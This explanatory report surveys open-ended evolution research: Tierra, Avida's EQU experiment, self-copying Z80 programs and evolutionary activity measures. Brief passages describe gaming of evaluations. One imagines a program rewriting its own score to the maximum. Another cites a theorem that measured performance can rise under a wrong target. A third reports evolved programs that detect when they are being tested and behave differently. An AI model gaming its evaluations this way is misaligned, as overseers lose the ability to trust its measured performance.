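# Open-ended evolution and self-directed improvement in competing artificial populations

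## What do open-ended evolution and self-directed improvement mean?

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms instead of settling into a final state. The usual example is life on Earth, where single-celled ancestors gave rise to photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence over a few billion years. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, a field that studies man-made systems with lifelike behaviour, have tried to start a similar process in populations of computer programs. A related idea is self-directed improvement, in which the evolving systems take over some of their designers' work of making, testing or choosing variants. Neither term has an agreed definition. Researchers disagree about what counts as new and who decides what counts as better.

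### Variation, heredity and selection in a machine

Suppose a computer's memory holds 100 short programs, each a list of instructions that steers a dot around a grid with food on it. The computer copies the programs and occasionally changes one instruction by mistake, which creates variation. Copies otherwise keep their parent's instructions, so programs that steer well tend to have offspring that steer well, which is heredity. Selection means that some variants leave more copies than others. Suppose an error gives one program a useful turn at the wall, and each program with the turn leaves two copies per generation while every other program leaves one. After seven generations, 128 of the 227 programs, or 56 per cent, have the turn. If the memory has room for only 100 programs, the computer must delete the surplus, so the programs compete for space.

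Biologists call the inherited description (here the list of instructions) the genotype, and the resulting body or behaviour (here the path of the dot) the phenotype. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, uses this distinction to divide every evolutionary system into three processes: generating a phenotype from a genotype, evaluating individuals to determine which reproduce and how often, and reproducing with variation. A designer can hard-code any of these processes or leave it to the system's components.

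The evaluator is whatever test, score or judge decides which variants stay, and it matters most for the rest of this report. In a genetic algorithm, the standard tool of evolutionary computation, a programmer defines a score, such as how much food a program finds in 200 steps, and the machine copies the high scorers. This is called imposed selection. Natural selection in a machine has no written score, so variants spread only by surviving and copying themselves.

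*Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990) describes two early systems that show the contrast. Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs" are tree-like line drawings that grow from a few simple genes. A human breeder looks at a set of mutated drawings and picks the pleasing ones to breed again. VENUS, a simulation by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues, developed from Core Wars, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory. In VENUS the programs mutate, and no person selects among them. Every memory location receives a steady supply of "resources", and a program can run only where it has enough of them. When resources were plentiful, Rasmussen's group saw programs that copied themselves and split emerge from a structured random start.

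Few systems fall entirely on one side. According to Taylor, all existing artificial systems hard-code some or most of the three processes. He puts even novelty search on the imposed side. This algorithm ignores performance and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, but a human still wrote the formula that measures the difference.

When selection does not use an explicit score, an individual's fitness is also not fixed. *Creativity in Evolution* explains that it changes as others are born and die around the individual, whose own adaptation changes the conditions for them. Coevolution is evolution in which the fitness of each variant depends on other evolving variants. Continual adaptation to adapting rivals is called Red Queen dynamics, after a hypothesis Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973, and it may leave the rivals' relative standing unchanged.

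### What counts as open-ended?

*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) begins by separating two meanings of "end". A process can be open-ended because it does not stop, or because it has no specific objective. A roll of the dice has no objective but stops within a second. A system that repeats the same cycle forever does not stop, but it has already settled into its final pattern. Biological evolution is open-ended in both senses.

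Banzhaf and colleagues found four kinds of definition of open-ended evolution in the literature. The most common is the continued production of novelty. In Tim Taylor's 1999 version, a system's components keep evolving new forms instead of "grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position. Taylor added that this need not involve any progress. The second kind, unbounded evolution, comes from Mark Bedau's work and has statistical tests. The third requires that complexity keep growing. The fourth makes open-ended evolution part of the definition of life. Thomas Ray, who built an early world of self-copying programs, would call a system living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution.

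Continual novelty is too easy to produce to define open-ended evolution by itself. At a workshop in York in 2015, Alastair Channon gave the example of variable-length strings of ones and zeros in an environment that favours longer strings. New adaptive traits will keep appearing for ever, each one digit longer than the last. Requiring complexity to grow could exclude such cases, but not if complexity is measured crudely, for example by length. Channon also objected that if growing complexity is part of the definition, nobody can go on to ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow. Banzhaf and colleagues concluded that continual novelty seems necessary for open-endedness but not sufficient, and that continual growth of complexity seems sufficient but not necessary.

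The York participants drew a different lesson, which Taylor, Bedau and colleagues published in 2016 in *Open-Ended Evolution*. They argued that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution and that researchers should say which one they mean. They also separated hallmarks, which an observer can see in a system's behaviour, from mechanisms, which are hypotheses about what produces the hallmarks, such as a large enough population or a large enough space of possible forms. The hallmarks they list are the ongoing appearance of new adaptations and new kinds of entities, ongoing growth in the complexity of the entities or their interactions, the evolution of evolvability (a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variants), and repeated major transitions, in which reproducing individuals become parts of a larger reproducing whole, as cells did in animals.

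Separating the signs of open-endedness from its suspected causes matters because a programmer who builds a huge space of possible forms into a simulation has supplied only a suspected cause and still has to show the effect. The two categories overlap, since evolvability and major transitions can each be a sign of one kind of open-endedness and a cause of another. Every kind of open-endedness must also be ongoing, so a single new adaptation or major transition does not qualify as open-ended evolution.

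Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, found that the York categories overlapped. A new kind of entity may exist only because it has a new adaptation, and it may be more complex as well, so that one event falls under three headings. After a workshop in Tokyo they proposed a shorter list, the ongoing generation of:

- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions
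- evolution of evolvability
- major transitions
- semantic evolution, meaning change in what the elements of a system signify to one another, as when users of a photo-sharing site combine tags in new ways.

The problem is the word "interesting", which Packard and colleagues admit is vague and subjective. They needed it because Arend Hintze had built a system that endlessly produces new entities that are statistically very similar. One study of patents tried a more objective substitute, counting a new cluster of technology as interesting if a learning algorithm can detect it in the data. This works for patents, but it makes what counts as interesting depend on the algorithm.

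*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus on a definition. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a world of language-model agents without pre-specified objectives, attributes the difficulty to most definitions requiring researchers to name the entities and dimensions of interest beforehand, while an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proposes a more quantitative definition, under which a setting is open-ended if increasingly valuable performance requires a learner to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not fall to zero. This would exclude much of the variety that has no value, but someone must still decide what makes performance valuable.

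### Exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty

If novelty depends on the observer's description, one option is to make that description explicit, as Banzhaf and colleagues did with models and meta-models. A model describes the system, and a meta-model contains the concepts used to build such models. Taylor adopted the scheme with new names and gave examples from simulations of virtual creatures.

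Exploratory novelty fits within the current model. For example, if a creature appears with limbs of a new length, the observer only has to enter a new value for limb length, which the model already includes. A biological example would be a new vertebrate species with a different number of vertebrae.

Expansive novelty requires a change to the model, but the concepts in the meta-model are still enough to describe it. For example, if creatures that moved only like snakes evolve legs and walk, the observer has to add walking to the model as a new way of moving forward on land, which is an existing concept.

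Transformational novelty adds a concept that the meta-model lacked, as when something first flies in a world where everything moved on the ground. Taylor's examples from nature include winged flight, the first visual systems and the major transitions.

Taylor and Banzhaf's group disagree about exploratory novelty. The 2025 paper *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* restates the stricter position that such variation is normal in any dynamical system, so an open-ended system has to keep changing the model or the meta-model. Taylor counts exploratory novelty because a finite space can still be too large for evolution to exhaust. A genome with only 300 two-way choices has about 2 × 10^90 variants. He seems right for practical purposes, but people who compare a simulation with the biosphere have more in mind than a system that only varies limb length.

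Banzhaf and Taylor also use different baselines. On Banzhaf's account, the first major transition adds the concept of a major transition to the meta-model, so later ones no longer count as transformational. Taylor compares each transition with the observer's initial description, so every major transition qualifies. Both classifications depend on the observer's description. An observer whose concepts already included "movement through any medium" might classify the first flight as only expansive.

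### Why artificial life calls it a grand challenge

The organisers of the Seventh International Conference on Artificial Life wanted a list of open problems that would do for their field what David Hilbert's had done for mathematics. *Open Problems in Artificial Life* (Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, 2000) presents the resulting fourteen problems. The sixth is to "determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life." It concerns contingency, or how much would turn out the same if life's history unfolded again. Nobody can rerun the history of the Earth, but a working artificial system could be run many times.

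The other reason for the label is that nobody has been able to write the program. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) compared natural evolution to a single run of one algorithm that invented all of nature and has not finished. Most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge on a solution or get stuck, and even those built for variety eventually stop producing anything new. Stanley and colleagues were still optimistic. They argued that a brain with trillions of connections is very hard to design by hand, but that the process that produced it may be much simpler to describe. This is a conjecture, and they conceded that the solution had proved harder to find than it first appeared.

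Researchers also disagree about what the obstacle is. Some participants at York, including Simon McGregor, thought it sensible to assume by default that existing systems are unbounded and might just need more time and larger worlds. Others thought essential conditions were missing. Packard and colleagues concluded in 2019 that artificial-life models could not yet achieve the open-endedness of biological evolution, and Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, still judged the challenge far from solved.

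### Change, improvement and the choice of standard

A system can change, improve against a fixed standard, improve the process that produces its improvements, or set its own standard. It can do one of these without doing the next, though discussions of evolving machines often treat them as the same.

Hintze's system never stops producing new entities, but the later ones are no better than the earlier ones at anything. Change can still produce improvement as a by-product. Stanley and Lehman ran novelty search on simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, selecting only for behaviour unlike what had come before. The robots learned to walk, though the selection rule did not guarantee it, and on average they walked significantly better than robots bred conventionally to walk well.

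The food-finding programs are an example of improvement against a fixed standard. Their scores rise, while the mutation rate and the copying routine stay as the programmer wrote them. Such improvement can be very narrow. In simulations of a protocell (a minimal self-reproducing chemical system) designed by Rasmussen, evolution optimised only the metabolic rate. Such improvement can also last a long time. Taylor and colleagues report that in Richard Lenski's laboratory experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, fitness has kept rising along a curve with no upper bound, and one population evolved a drastically new trait.

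If each program passes on its own mutation rate or copying routine, lineages with better ways of producing variants can win out, and the process of improvement itself improves. Taylor shows why the designer's standard still limits such a system. Better variation may move a population off a local peak, a form that no small change can improve, but if the evaluation stays fixed, evolution still halts once every individual reaches the best possible score.

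Self-directed improvement begins when a system shapes how it searches. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite the code they run on. The system tests each rewritten agent and starts the next round from the changes that work. Lo and Zhao also model a simplified population whose members choose how many variants of themselves to try. They prove that if the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants takes the population to the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance goes up. The model has only two possible actions, so the theorem does not establish how often real systems have wrong targets. It does show that a system can control its search without having a good standard for judging the results.

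A system that sets its own standard would go further. Taylor's example is an intelligent species that evolves inside the system and begins to practise artificial selection, as humans did with farming. VENUS is a weaker case. No human wrote a score, and the programs form part of one another's environment, but none of them chose survival as a goal. Freedom to set the standard also doesn't guarantee improvement, because a program that could rewrite its own score might give itself the maximum without otherwise changing.

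### Farmer and Belin's forecast

The idea that evolving machines might take over their own evolution is as old as the field. J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin set it out in "Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution", an essay in the 1991 volume *Artificial Life II*. They predicted that a new class of organisms was likely to emerge within fifty to a hundred years. Humans would originally design these organisms, but they would then reproduce and evolve into something else.

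Farmer and Belin based their argument on a contrast between two kinds of inheritance. In Darwinian evolution, only genes pass to the offspring, and the variation in them is random. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had believed that parents also pass on what they acquire in life, so that a giraffe that stretches its neck has longer-necked young. He was wrong about giraffes, but Farmer and Belin pointed out that culture does work this way, since people hand on what they have learned, and that culture changes far faster than biology. A computer-based organism would have a genome that is easy to read and edit. At first humans would edit it for commercial purposes, much as engineers already change the blueprints of cars. As the organisms became more intelligent, they could increasingly edit it themselves. Farmer and Belin compared this to a giraffe that realises its offspring would benefit from longer necks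 and genetically engineers them.

They estimated that machines would have roughly the raw power of a human brain by about 2025, because computing power had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years. If the estimate was off by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only twenty years. Software was the harder part, because it needed conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. If only a few were missing, they expected artificial life to fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century. They thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. They feared military uses most, because once self-reproducing war machines existed, dismantling them might be impossible even if everyone agreed to it, so they wanted treaties in advance. They also thought artificial life might be humanity's most beautiful creation, and warned against shunning it out of fear.

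The essay is weak evidence, and Farmer and Belin acknowledged that they had been intentionally provocative and might be wrong. They predicted the speed-up by analogy with culture and gave no model. The weakest step is the assumption that an organism able to edit its genome could also foresee what an edit would do, which they said biologists could not yet do with DNA. Their own examples fell far short of the forecast. Computer viruses copied themselves well enough, but random changes almost always broke them, and they evolved mainly because human programmers rewrote them. The self-copying programs in VENUS were sturdier but had still not got past a fairly simple level of complexity. Farmer and Belin wrote that making such patterns robust enough to keep evolving towards more complex states was probably the central problem in the study of artificial life.

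## What did the first populations of competing programs produce?

In the same volume as Farmer and Belin's essay, Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, proposed a way around the fragility of self-copying programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), a world of programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer. The real computer treats these programs only as data, so they cannot spread from it like a virus. The simulation also let Ray design a machine language in which programs could evolve.

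Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and none of them contains a number. In Core Wars, where instructions do contain numbers, nominally ten operations become about 10^11 distinct instructions. Tierran programs also do without numerical addresses. Each jump instruction instead has a short pattern of blank instructions after it, made up of two kinds, 0 and 1. The computer searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern, so a jump followed by 0001 lands at the nearest 1110. Ray took the idea from proteins, which find each other by matching shapes. Such a jump still works if the code around it shifts position, and it can also land inside another program.

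### One ancestor in a shared memory

Ray set aside a block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions, and placed a single program of 80 instructions in it. This ancestor can only copy itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a free block of that length. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and then executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the daughter its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps.

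A program can write only in its own block and in the block it has reserved for a daughter, but it can read and run any code in the soup, including its neighbours'.

The programs compete for processor time and space. Tierra gives each program a short slice of time in turn. When programs fill about 80 per cent of the soup, a routine called the reaper starts to remove them. Newborn programs join the bottom of the reaper's queue, and the program at the top dies. A program moves up a place when it makes an error and moves down when it correctly executes certain difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to die early, and the others become more likely to die as they age. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper there would be no room for anything new to be born.

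Variation comes mostly from copying errors. Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. It also flips a random bit in the soup about once per 10,000 executed instructions, and it sometimes executes an instruction slightly wrong, for example by adding two instead of one.

This scheme does not score the programs, so they evolve by natural selection. The ancestor's descendants filled the soup after about 400,000 executed instructions, when they numbered about 375. From then on, new programs needed space freed by dead ones.

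### Parasites, resistant hosts and cheaters

The pattern 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copying routine. If a mutation flips one particular bit, the pattern becomes 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80, so its daughter contains only those 45 instructions and lacks the copying routine.

The daughter cannot reproduce alone. But if an intact program lies within a few hundred instructions, the daughter's search for the pattern 1100 finds it there, and the daughter uses that program's copying routine to reproduce. Ray called such programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. They do not harm their hosts directly, but they compete strongly with them because they are shorter.

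Parasites cannot displace their hosts completely. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, and each failure moves them up the reaper's queue. Ray switched mutation off and saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do in the standard equations of ecology. Parasites could also preserve variety. In one experiment, he started with hosts of 20 lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated it with the 45-instruction parasite present, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. This result is suggestive at most, because it comes from one pair of runs.

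Hosts then evolved resistance. Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two 79-instruction programs, and the parasite soon disappeared. Populations of 79-instruction programs kept parasites out for long periods, but a 51-instruction parasite sometimes got in eventually. Ray tested fifteen 51-instruction variants against a resistant host, and only one could invade.

Another 80-instruction program, called a "hyper-parasite", differed from the ancestor in 19 places and exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control. It replaces the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives.

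Programs of 61 instructions evolved among these relatives. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because one of their jumps had to land in a neighbour's tail. Later, cheaters of 27 instructions occupied the space between them and intercepted the jumps.

Ray concluded that much of the evolution in Tierra consisted of programs adapting to other programs, and that they in effect invented their own fitness functions. This is a fair reading, since no rule in the system mentions or rewards parasites. His design still made parasites possible, because programs could run each other's code, though not overwrite it, and flipping one bit in his ancestor program was enough to make a parasite.

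### Why the genomes shrank

Under the usual settings, every program received an equal time slice. Copying 40 instructions takes about half as many steps as copying 80, so a program half as long can reproduce about twice as often. Any mutation that removed unnecessary code therefore gave a program a reproductive advantage.

*Evolutionary Optimization* (Ray, 1995) reports that the smallest program that could copy itself without a host had 22 instructions. It took 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor, which made it 5.75 times as efficient. Ray also repeated the run, changing only the sequence of random numbers. In every run the programs eventually stopped shrinking, even with much more time, but their minimum length varied, and some runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions. Those populations had apparently reached local optima from which no easy step led to the 22-instruction form.

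A longer program could copy itself faster than a shorter one. The ancestor's copying loop moves one instruction, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to the start. In *An intricate adaptation*, Ray (1995) reports that a program at the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions moved three instructions on each pass, which saved most of the checks and jumps. Programmers call this technique loop unrolling. Ray (1996) compared a 23-instruction program that needed at best 4.96 steps per instruction copied with a 26-instruction program that copied two per pass and needed 3.73. At those rates, the longer program copied itself in about 97 steps and the shorter one in about 114.

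Lance Williams, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, regarded the ways of copying that evolved in Tierra as novel but degenerate. He wanted a replicator more complex than its ancestor, so he built programs that reproduce by compiling their own source code. The unrolled loop is slight evidence against his view because it was longer and faster than the loop it replaced, though it did the same job in the same way with fewer wasted steps.

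The shrinking also depended on a setting in the operating system, which let Ray make the time slice proportional to a program's length raised to some power. With a power of one, length brings neither an advantage nor a penalty. In these size-neutral runs, program lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. When Ray favoured long programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. Although the system had no explicit fitness score, this setting largely determined whether programs evolved to be shorter or longer.

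### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, removes most of the contact between programs. Each program has its own memory and processor and occupies one cell of a grid, so it cannot use a neighbour's copying routine. Standish points out in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that this originally made reproduction rate the only trait that mattered. Christoph Adami's group made the system more interesting by giving the programs computing tasks and rewarding success with extra processor time.

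Richard Lenski, the biologist who started the long *E. coli* experiment, worked with Ofria and two others on *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). The paper used Avida to study Darwin's question of how a complex feature such as the eye can evolve if it needs many parts that seem useless without one another. For the complex feature, the researchers chose a logic function called EQU, for "equals", which takes two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions in Avida's language, nand, does any logic. It outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 1. EQU needs at least five nands, along with other instructions that move the results to the right place. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions and could not reproduce.

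Each population started as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any logic function. Fifteen instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. The computer miscopied 0.25 per cent of instructions and occasionally inserted or deleted one. Each new program went into a random nearby cell and replaced the program there.

A program received processor time in proportion to its length, multiplied by a reward for every logic function it performed. The two simplest functions each doubled its time. Harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Each function counted only once in a program's life. Because the rewards multiplied together, a program that performed all eight simpler functions ran about a million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

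Of the 50 populations, 23 evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more in which they still rewarded EQU but not the simpler functions. None of these populations evolved EQU, although they produced more variants on average, about 21 million each compared with 12 million in the first 50.

No particular simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. The researchers removed the reward for each of the eight simpler functions, and for each pair of them, which gave 36 environments, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34 per cent), compared with 46 per cent when every function was rewarded. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The populations needed enough rewarded intermediate steps, but which steps were rewarded mattered much less.

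Because Avida records every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace the evolution of EQU step by step. In the population they studied most closely, 111 mutational steps led from the ancestor to the first program with EQU. Forty-five of these increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU was one of the most harmful. It destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the program with EQU, EQU disappeared, so that particular path depended on a mutation that was harmful when it first appeared.

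The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions that the program could still perform. This matches Darwin's explanation that evolution builds complex features from parts that already do something else.

Lenski and colleagues rewarded useful intermediate steps, which could be seen as rigging the experiment. They raised this objection themselves and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. That answer is convincing as a defense of Darwin's theory, but the objection still matters for open-ended evolution because humans chose which functions to reward and gave EQU the largest reward. Avida's programs copy themselves, so selection is partly natural, but the rewards add artificial selection. Programs evolved their own ways to perform EQU, needing anywhere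 from 17 to 43 instructions, but the rewards covered only nine functions, so evolving a tenth would have earned nothing.

### Inventive at first, then level

Ray claimed in 1991 that Tierra's programs showed open-ended evolution, and the variety in the early results made this plausible. One run of 2.56 billion instructions generated programs of 1,180 different lengths, and 367 of those lengths reached a population of five or more. However, a count of lengths cannot show whether later programs contain anything that earlier ones lacked.

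Standish tried to measure that directly. His idea is that a program contains a lot of information if few other programs would behave the same way. Suppose a program has 80 instructions, and 20 of them could be anything at all without changing what it does. Only the other 60 carry information, so its complexity is 60 instructions, or 300 bits, since it takes five bits to specify one of 32 instructions. In general, if N is the number of possible instructions and ω(s, x) is the number of programs up to length s that behave like program x, the complexity of x is

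C(x) = s log₂ N − log₂ ω(s, x), as s grows without limit.

Under this definition, random code has no complexity because nearly all random programs do nothing and so behave alike. Adding useless instructions to a program doesn't raise its measured complexity either.

Standish tested the programs from a long size-neutral run of Tierra against each other in pairs to decide which ones behave alike. This sorted them into 26 types. He then estimated how many mutants of each type would behave the same, which took nearly eight years of processor time spread over many machines.

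During a run of six billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not grow. The ancestor had a complexity score of about 70, and none of the other types listed scored higher. A program of 397 instructions from the middle of the run, five times as long as the ancestor, scored about 34, so it contained half as much information.

The result comes from a single run, which Standish notes was not especially long, and it depends on his definition of behaviour. Tests in pairs can detect the social programs only indirectly, because their interactions involve three programs at once. A different definition would give different numbers, though it would have to differ a lot to turn the decline into growth.

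The measurement agrees with what Standish says researchers had long recognised, that neither Tierra nor Avida was open-ended. He writes that both produced a rich diversity of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out". The usual explanation is that the programs use up the possibilities of a simple environment. Two attempts to supply a richer one had mixed results. Adami's group gave Avida's programs a series of arithmetic tasks, and complexity rose, but humans had supplied the tasks. Ray's team built a version of Tierra that spread across the Internet, hoping that programs would adapt to its natural complexity. Multicellular programs survived mutation there, but complexity did not grow. The best-known claimed exception is Geb, Alastair Channon's world of simulated creatures. The claim depends on statistical tests of evolutionary activity.

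### From random bytes to self-copying code

Tierra and Avida begin with a human-written ancestor. VENUS had shown that self-copying programs could emerge from a structured random start. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues went further in *Computational Life* (2024), filling a memory with random programs that could overwrite one another when they met. Programs that copied themselves appeared and took over, with no ancestor and no fitness score. This happened in a minimal language called BFF and in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor.

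In July 2026, a team that includes several of the same researchers added problem-solving to this soup. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) uses 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, divided among 32 separate grids, or niches. Each niche has its own polynomial, such as n² + n, for its programs to calculate. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so all but the simplest polynomials require a loop of additions.

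The simulation runs for a million rounds. In every round, each program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. Pairs of programs then meet, usually neighbours, but in 5 per cent of cases the partner can come from any niche. Before they interact, the computer tests one of them on three inputs. A program that fails has a 30 per cent chance of going on to interact, while one that passes has a chance close to 100 per cent, less a small penalty for every step it used.

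When two programs interact, the computer joins them into one stretch of 64 bytes, runs the code from the first byte for up to 512 instructions, and cuts the result in half. The system has no copying command, so a program reproduces only if the code happens to copy one half over the other. Correct answers here only bring more opportunities to meet other programs, whereas in Avida they speed up copying. A program that solves its polynomial but cannot copy itself is soon overwritten by one that can.

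Cicala and colleagues report that self-copying and problem-solving both emerged consistently from random bytes, and that the programs that came to dominate a niche tended to do both.

The tasks also changed how the programs copied themselves. The earliest successful copiers consisted of pairs of instructions, with each pair moving two bytes into the partner. Copying 32 bytes took sixteen pairs, which filled the whole program, so the number of solved tasks fell as these copiers spread. Later, a copier that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that moves a whole block of memory, took over. This copier needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for arithmetic. When the researchers removed the tasks, LDIR copiers still took over because they tolerate mutations better, but they took longer. When the researchers disabled LDIR and the instructions most like it, a more complicated copier with its own loop replaced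 the early form. Without tasks, that change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

The comparison has a flaw, part of which Cicala and colleagues mention. Every chosen program interacted in the runs without tasks, whereas only 30 per cent of those that failed a task did so in the runs with tasks. Mutations arrived at the same rate per round in both, so programs without tasks accumulated fewer mutations between one copy and the next. This alone could have reduced the advantage of a copier that tolerates errors.

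Third, as the researchers raised the penalty for running time, programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. One of the processor's registers holds the input during the test, which is zero only one time in sixteen, but the same register always holds zero during an interaction. In a minority of runs, some programs evolved to check this register and stop early only if it was not zero, so they saved steps under test and still had time to copy themselves afterwards. This became more common as the penalty rose, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

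The fourth finding resembles the EQU result. Cicala and colleagues gave single tasks to populations of 524,288 programs, 32 times the size of a niche. These populations solved only the simpler polynomials, even when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. The connected niches solved many more, because programs that could do an easy task sometimes landed in a niche with a harder one. Without any exchange between niches, they solved nothing harder than linear functions, and when half of all meetings drew on the whole population, performance on the harder tasks fell.

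The researchers traced which niches had seeded which, then trained a whole population along a common route. This population did markedly better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than one that went through n, n² and n³ in turn, so the easiest order of tasks was not the best. The tracing is approximate because it records the last solved niche from which a lineage had received material, and the useful code may have come from somewhere else.

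The experiment also included a control with copying built in, as in a conventional evolutionary algorithm. The control solved more of the hard tasks, because programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and were always copied exactly. Populations that had to evolve their own copying reached the same solutions by more varied routes, but this gave them no advantage in problem-solving. In a larger version with 64 niches, programs computed polynomials up to the sixth degree. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that the 32-byte size limits what can evolve. They also chose all the tasks, every one of which was a polynomial.

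## How is open-ended evolution measured?

To test whether a population is still evolving anything new, an observer first filters out the variants that last only by chance, because every evolving population contains many failed mutants and lucky survivors. The observer then measures something about the remaining variants, such as how many there are, how long they have lasted or how much information they contain. Researchers have proposed several methods for each step. Soros and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed gold-standard measure, and the choice of measure can determine whether a system is judged open-ended.

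### Evolutionary activity statistics

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard published the first of these measures in 1992. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard turned them into a test for both simulations and fossils. They reasoned that an innovation matters if it persists and stays in use.

The researcher begins by choosing the components to follow, which may be genes, whole genotypes or groups of species. Each component i has a counter, its activity aᵢ(t), which goes up by one at every time step in which the component exists. Activity is therefore just age. If a component dies out, its activity drops to zero. Four statistics follow from the counters:

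- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present at time t.
- Total cumulative activity, A_cum(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), is the sum of their ages.
- Mean activity is the total divided by the diversity.
- New activity, A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) Σ aᵢ(t), includes only components whose activity lies between two values, a₀ and a₁. These components have only just become old enough for their age to suggest that they are useful.

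Bedau and colleagues use a shadow run to decide how old a component must be to count. The shadow copies the mutation rate and the number and timing of births and deaths from the real run, but it picks at random which individual reproduces or dies, so a genotype can last a long time in it only by luck. They compare the ages of components in the two runs and find the age at which the two distributions cross. Ages above this point are more typical of the real run than of the shadow. They set a₀ slightly below the crossing point and a₁ slightly above it.

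In a hypothetical example with four variants over five generations, the shadow run gives a crossing point at age 3, and the window includes only that age.

| | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of W | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Activity of X | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity of Y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Activity of Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Diversity | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
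| Total activity | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

W reaches age 3 in the third generation, when two variants exist, so new activity is 3/2 = 1.5. Y reaches age 3 in the fourth generation, when three variants exist, so new activity is 3/3 = 1. X dies too early to count, and Z is still too young. In the fifth generation, total activity rises by 3 although no other variant reaches age 3. Old survivors can raise the total by themselves, so the test also measures new activity.

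### Three classes of evolution

Bedau and colleagues used these statistics to sort evolving systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all shadow runs |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

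In class 3, total activity grows without limit because the number of components does. A quantity f(t) is called unbounded if its highest value so far grows at least in proportion to time, meaning that this value divided by t stays above zero as t goes to infinity. New activity is called positive if its average over time stays above zero.

Echo is a simulated world by John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms. Its agents carry strings of letters that determine whether they fight, trade or mate when they meet. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the chance that agents interact and a tax on the agents' resources. With mutation close to zero or its maximum, Echo behaved like its shadow. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction and a substantial tax, it reached class 2, but it did not reach class 3 at any setting.

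For comparison, they used two fossil data sets, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity in both kept growing over the long run despite mass extinctions, so they put the biosphere in class 3.

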